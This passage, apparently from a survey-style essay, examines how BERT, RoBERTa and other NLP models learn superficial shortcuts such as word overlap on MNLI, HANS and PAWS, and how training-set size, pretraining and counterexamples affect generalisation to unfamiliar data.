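All four models, including the two recurrent networks, behave much as if they used the shortcut, though BERT does so a little less. People don't make this mistake. Three annotators with a background in linguistics got 97% of a sample right, and crowd workers got 76%, with about the same accuracy on both halves.

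### Too few counterexamples to move the curve

McCoy and colleagues also counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The second sentence follows from the first in 2,158 of these pairs and doesn't in 261, so assuming that it follows is right 89% of the time.

The 261 counterexamples are 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs. If the test data contain the same share, a model that learned to get all of them right would gain 0.07 points of accuracy. That is six or seven of the 9,815 pairs in the MNLI development set, and the gain is smaller than the standard error of a score of 84% on that set, which is about 0.4 points. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, count 727 such pairs, perhaps because they matched words differently, but the gain would still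 be only 0.19 points.

An ordinary learning curve therefore can't show whether a model learned the shortcut or the rule. Codelength is hardly more sensitive, because 261 confident mistakes at 6.6 bits each add about 1.7 kbits, while the labels of the whole training set take roughly 300 kbits to encode.

Small subsets contain very few counterexamples to the shortcut. A 1% sample of MNLI has about 3 by the lower count and 7 by the higher. Even these may not help a network learn about word order. In 133 of the 261 pairs, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a network could classify them correctly by associating "not" with contradiction.

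### One hundred fine-tuned BERTs

Models that perform about equally well on MNLI can differ widely on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned BERT-Base on the full MNLI training set 100 times, changing only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples.

| Accuracy over 100 runs | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
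|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, shared words, shortcut wrong | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| HANS, run of words, shortcut wrong | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| HANS, grammatical unit, shortcut wrong | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |
| Subject and object swapped (part of "shared words") | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |

None of these runs failed in the way fine-tuning on small datasets can. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI development pairs. But one run correctly identified who visited whom two thirds of the time, while another never did.

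The BERT model in the original HANS experiment scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, which was unlucky, since the mean across runs is 19%. The standard deviation is 12 points, so the difference between two models' average scores has a standard error of 7.6 points with 5 runs per model and 3.4 points with 25. Comparing models on HANS with one run each is close to worthless unless the difference is very large.

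The variation may reflect distinct solutions rather than noise around a single one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work on the same 100 models. The models that handle shared words well and those that follow the shortcut lie in separate regions of low training loss, and gradually changing the weights from one kind to the other produces worse models along the way. Fine-tuning seems to end in one region or the other largely by chance.

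The weakness still appears in *UNMASK* (2026), where three ordinary fine-tuning runs of BERT averaged 9.5% accuracy on the misleading pairs with shared words, with a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points.

### What counterexamples teach

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned networks with and without pretraining for up to 20 passes over MNLI and QQP, with five seeds each. They tested the QQP models on PAWS, a set of 677 question pairs. The questions in each pair use nearly the same words but often differ in meaning, such as whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, and whether all dogs are dumb or some are smart. The ESIM scores come from earlier papers.

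| Accuracy | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT-Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining helps a lot on HANS, and larger models pretrained on more text do even better. It barely helps on PAWS, where BERT-Base does worse than the same network without pretraining, although BERT-Base is 8 points better on QQP.

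Pretraining helped these models learn to reject the shortcut from a few counterexamples, but mostly didn't remove the need for them. Tu and colleagues removed these counterexamples, which are training pairs where the second sentence shares many words with the first but doesn't follow from it, starting with the highest overlap. HANS accuracy fell steadily. By the time they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were near 50%, no better than the networks without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm.

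Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT-Base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. It reached 62.5 on HANS with this longer training, compared with 53.8 after the usual three passes. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also reports that training BERT beyond ten passes significantly improves HANS scores. A researcher who stops training when accuracy on familiar data levels off will therefore underestimate what BERT can learn from the same labels.

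Some patterns need many more counterexamples than others. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on samples of HANS and PAWS. The models all reached 100% on HANS quickly, but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with all 11,990 examples. HANS sentences come from a few dozen templates and average 9 words, while PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complicated grammar. QQP contains only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS type, which is probably too few.

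In their first HANS paper, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen trained BERT and ESIM, a recurrent network based on BiLSTMs, on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS and ESIM at least 99%, so ESIM can represent the right rule for these sentences. The researchers also withheld six of the 30 templates at a time and tested the networks on those six. On the 15 templates in which the shortcut misleads, BERT averaged 56% and ESIM 35%. On the other 15, BERT averaged 73% and ESIM 71%.

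BERT's advantage over ESIM on new templates varied widely. When the missing template had a clause such as "who the tourists saw" at the end of the first sentence, BERT scored 84% and ESIM 4%. When the missing template used the passive, both scored 0%, probably because the remaining passive examples all had the opposite label. The individual figures come from single runs and could easily change, but an average difference of 21 points over 15 templates is fairly good evidence that BERT generalises better from counterexamples.

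### How much pretraining changes the preference

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, the paper that introduced the MiniBERTas, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much counter-evidence a pretrained network needs to reject a superficial rule. They wrote 20 artificial classification tasks in which two rules explain the training labels equally well. One rule is linguistic, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other is superficial, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The test sentences follow the linguistic rule and contradict the superficial one, so the test scores show which rule the network adopted.

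Warstadt et al. (2020) fine-tuned 12 RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words, and the published RoBERTa-Base, pretrained on about 30 billion. In some runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones whose labels fit only the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which most networks switched to the linguistic rule |
|---|---|
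| 1 million | still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already switching at 0% |

Each training set had 10,000 examples, so 0.1% is 10 sentences. Even without counterexamples to the superficial rule, RoBERTa-Base often followed the linguistic one, though it still followed the superficial one much of the time.

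Most of the networks could recognise the linguistic features. Nearly all did well when Warstadt and colleagues gave them tasks that only one rule explained, though those pretrained on less than 100 million words struggled with two of the four features. The networks needed far less text to learn to represent a feature than to learn to prefer it. Their preference also depended on the alternative, as they rarely used sentence length as a shortcut but readily used capitalisation.

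These percentages don't transfer directly to MNLI, because the superficial rule applies to every sentence in the artificial tasks, whereas only 0.6% of MNLI pairs have complete word overlap. MNLI's counterexamples make up 0.07% of all its pairs but 11% of those with complete overlap, and it is unclear which figure has more effect on what the network learns.

### Falling first, then rising

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, show that BERT picks up cues quickly. They added a digit to 30% of the MNLI pairs. The digit matched the correct label in most of these pairs and a wrong label in the rest. Early in training, BERT classified 100% of test pairs correctly when the digit matched the correct label, and almost none when it matched a wrong one.

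They also fine-tuned BERT-Base on 2,000 ordinary MNLI examples, ten times with different samples and seeds. Excluding one failed run, accuracy was 61% to 65%. BERT scored 79% to 85% on development pairs that a simple classifier could solve from word overlap alone, and 56% to 59% on the rest. In a similar split based on cues in the second sentence alone, it scored 72% to 77% on the solvable pairs and 48% to 50% on the rest. The cues account for a good part of what BERT learned from 2,000 labels, but not all of it, since its accuracy on the remaining pairs was still above the 33% expected from guessing.

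Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) give the clearest measurements of accuracy on unfamiliar data at different training-set sizes, in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They had RoBERTa-Large fill a blank with a word that stood for the label, such as "yes", "maybe" or "no", much as Aina and colleagues did with reviews. This method needs no new output layer, so the model can give answers before any fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 examples per label and took the median of five samples at each size. Besides MNLI and QQP, they used SNLI, with a test called Scramble that reorders words.

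| Trained on (tested on) | Familiar data, no labels | Familiar data, 512 per label | Unfamiliar data, no labels | Unfamiliar data, 512 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (HANS) | 51.1 | 84.3 | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| QQP (PAWS), F1 | 35.4 | 82.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| SNLI (Scramble) | 49.7 | 88.1 | 64.7 | 50.1 |

In all three cases, accuracy on familiar data rises steeply while accuracy on unfamiliar data falls. Median accuracy dropped below 10% on HANS pairs whose shared words are misleading. An MNLI sample with 512 examples per label has 1,536 pairs, and only one to three of them would be counterexamples. Changing the number of passes over the data didn't alter the pattern, so Utama and colleagues attribute it to the number of examples. More passes helped in Tu and colleagues' experiment, but their training set contained hundreds of counterexamples.

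Fine-tuning probably overwrote something useful. Penalising large changes to the pretrained weights raised HANS accuracy from 54.8 to 60.2, close to the 62.6 before fine-tuning, and lowered MNLI accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Together with Tu and colleagues' result for the full training set, these scores give a rough learning curve for RoBERTa-Large on HANS:

| Labelled MNLI examples | 0 | 1,536 | 1,536 | 393,000 |
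|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | prompt only | fine-tuning with a prompt | ordinary fine-tuning | ordinary fine-tuning, up to 20 passes |
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 89.1 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 77.1 |

The procedures differ, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but HANS accuracy falls by 8 to 10 points as the training set grows, then rises by more than 20. This order fits Marty and colleagues' compression account, in which models learn the simple shortcut first and the intended rule later. Two studies can therefore correctly report opposite effects of adding data if one covers smaller training sets and the other larger ones.

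### Fine-tuning large language models

Recent studies of large language models find similar reversals on other tasks, though few vary the training-set size over a wide range. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), LLaMA-3 models' scores improved as the number of fine-tuning examples grew from 60 to 240, then generally declined. With 1,920 examples, the result depended on how well the model already knew the training material.

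Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used invented formal languages so that no model could have seen the test data. They gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 example strings, either for fine-tuning or in the prompt. Fine-tuning was better than prompting on new strings from the same language. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both worked only for languages close to the one in the examples.

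Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on unfamiliar problems. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on easy arithmetic and logic problems and tested them on harder ones. For two of the three problem types, training the models to reproduce worked solutions sometimes made them less accurate on the harder problems than they were before training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers generally made them more accurate. The researchers didn't vary the number of examples, but their results suggest that the effect of more data depends on what the training rewards.

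Newer models still use shortcuts on inference tasks. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removes whole classes of words from test items, or shuffles the word order, so that people would struggle to answer. Earlier work had found that fine-tuned encoders kept most of their accuracy on such items. The study's eight large language models show the same pattern, even on items they can't have seen in pretraining.

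### When familiar and unfamiliar accuracy rise together

HANS and PAWS are extreme cases, because their designers chose examples on which a known shortcut fails. On many other shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data closely predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The points fell close to a straight line on most of the shifts they tested.

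The line appears after the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the matching point on a normal distribution. For example, 84% becomes 0.99, because 84% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.99 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose, for illustration, that every model scores 0.5 lower on this scale for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Models with 70%, 84% and 95% accuracy on familiar images would then have about 51%, 69% and 87% on unfamiliar ones. Each gain on familiar data brings a predictable gain on unfamiliar data.

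Changing the training-set size did not change the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data. Models trained on 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 fell on the same line as those trained on all of it, with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. For shifts like these, the learning curve on familiar data predicts the curve on unfamiliar data. Pretrained models sometimes fell on the same line as models trained from scratch, and sometimes on a different one.

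Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored from about 50% to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can even make the relation negative, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. They add that shortcuts can create this situation by crowding out the more complex features that matter.

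In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated more than 350 models on 16 datasets and found that, in many cases, accuracy on familiar data alone determined accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets. But models that received no training examples, or received them only in the prompt, were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. Ghosh and colleagues object that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned models for only two to five passes over the training data, which may have been too few.

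### Do models that need fewer labels generalise better?

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this question on 14 datasets in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* They trained each model on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results to compare models at equal accuracy on familiar data, because a model that does better on familiar data usually does better on unfamiliar data too. They call a model more robust if it scores higher on unfamiliar data than another model with the same accuracy on familiar data.

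They made three changes that reduce the number of labels needed. Each cell below gives the average effect on robustness at equal familiar accuracy.

| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a prompt | better, up to about 1,000 labels | better, up to about 130 labels | not tested |
| Larger BERT, from 2 to 24 layers | little change | better | little change |
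| More pretraining text, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens | better | better | little change |

Sample efficiency improved in every case Liu and colleagues tested, and robustness improved in about half. Results on some single datasets also differed from the averages. Fine-tuning BERT with a prompt on MNLI reduced the number of labels it needed but didn't make it more robust on SNLI. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, larger BERTs were less robust than smaller ones. IMDb's reviews are much longer than SST-2's single sentences, and they found that extra size didn't help the models handle longer texts.

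*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) compares ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Base with fine-tuning that predicts a word in a prompt, using between 0.05% and 10% of the training data. On news topics, the prompt method needed fewer labels. On yes-or-no questions, it was more accurate on deliberately altered text, even when the two methods were equally accurate on unaltered text. The altered text keeps the same task and source, so it is unfamiliar in a different way from a new dataset.

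### From fewer labels to better generalisation

Concluding that a model generalises better to unfamiliar data because it needs fewer labels assumes that its head start comes from knowledge of the task, that this knowledge is the rule people intended, and that the rule still gives the right answers on the new data.

There is good evidence that the head start comes largely from knowledge. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, BERT-Base without pretraining scored 17 points lower on MNLI than the same network with pretraining. But some of what looks like knowledge is an ability to find cues quickly. BERTs fine-tuned on 2,000 examples were over 20 points more accurate on pairs that word overlap could solve than on pairs it could not.

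It is much more doubtful that the models have learned the intended rule. McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT does well on tests that require telling a verb's subject from its object, yet their fine-tuned BERT scored 0% on sentences with the two swapped. Pretraining had given it the relevant information, but MNLI hadn't taught it to use it. The MiniBERTas had the same problem until they had seen much more text. RoBERTa-Large used the intended rule more before fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on 1,536 labelled examples.

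Whether the labelling rule learned from the training data still holds depends on the new dataset. It holds for MNLI's other genres, which were labelled under the same instructions. It holds less well when the new labels follow different conventions, as with the exam answers that GLUE-X uses in place of CoLA. SST-2 and IMDb agree on what counts as a favourable review, but a model trained on SST-2 may be unable to apply what it learned to IMDb's texts, which are ten times as long.

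The model that needs fewer labels can still do better on unfamiliar data when both models follow a shortcut. On HANS, BERT beats ESIM because it makes better use of the few counterexamples in MNLI, and this advantage disappears when they are removed. On PAWS, however, ESIM scores 38.9% and BERT-Base 36.1%, even though ESIM needs more labels than BERT to do well on QQP. All these scores are so low that they mainly measure how strictly each model follows the shortcut.

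### A more informative curve

Learning curves could settle the matter if they plotted accuracy on unfamiliar test data for both a pretrained model and a small recurrent one. Liu and colleagues' curves come closest, but they include only pretrained models.

Training-set sizes of 500, 2,000, 8,000, 32,000, 128,000 and 393,000 would cover most of MNLI's range. The samples would contain an average of about 0.3, 1, 5, 21, 85 and 261 counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut, respectively, by McCoy and colleagues' lower count. Researchers should report the actual number in each sample, because one random sample of 2,000 could easily contain none and another three. They should also plot accuracy separately for test pairs on which the shortcut works and those on which it fails, since an average accuracy of 50% could result from either guessing or complete reliance on the shortcut.

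Ten runs at each size, each with a new sample and seed, would give a standard error of about 4 points on the most variable part of HANS, if scores vary as much at every size as they did across the 100 BERTs. Two models at six sizes would need 120 training runs, far fewer than the 2,100 that Dodge and colleagues ran. Each figure should show the individual runs as well as their mean, because the mean alone can hide a mixture of good and bad runs.

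Several unfamiliar test sets are necessary, because success on one often does not predict success on another. Researchers should choose settings using only familiar validation data, but they should also show the effect of longer training, because BERT learns rare examples late. Plotting unfamiliar accuracy against familiar accuracy, as Miller and colleagues do, would show whether the pretrained model's lead on unfamiliar data is larger or smaller than its familiar accuracy implies.

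If accuracy on unfamiliar data stays flat as the training set grows, it becomes useful to plot accuracy against the number of labelled examples from the new source. Tu and colleagues do this for HANS and PAWS. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) does the same for models that plan routes on maps, adding 10, 100 or 1,000 maps with more complicated directions to the training data. When the training examples included the steps of a search algorithm, accuracy generally improved with each increase. For the original model, 10 extra maps gave no consistent improvement.
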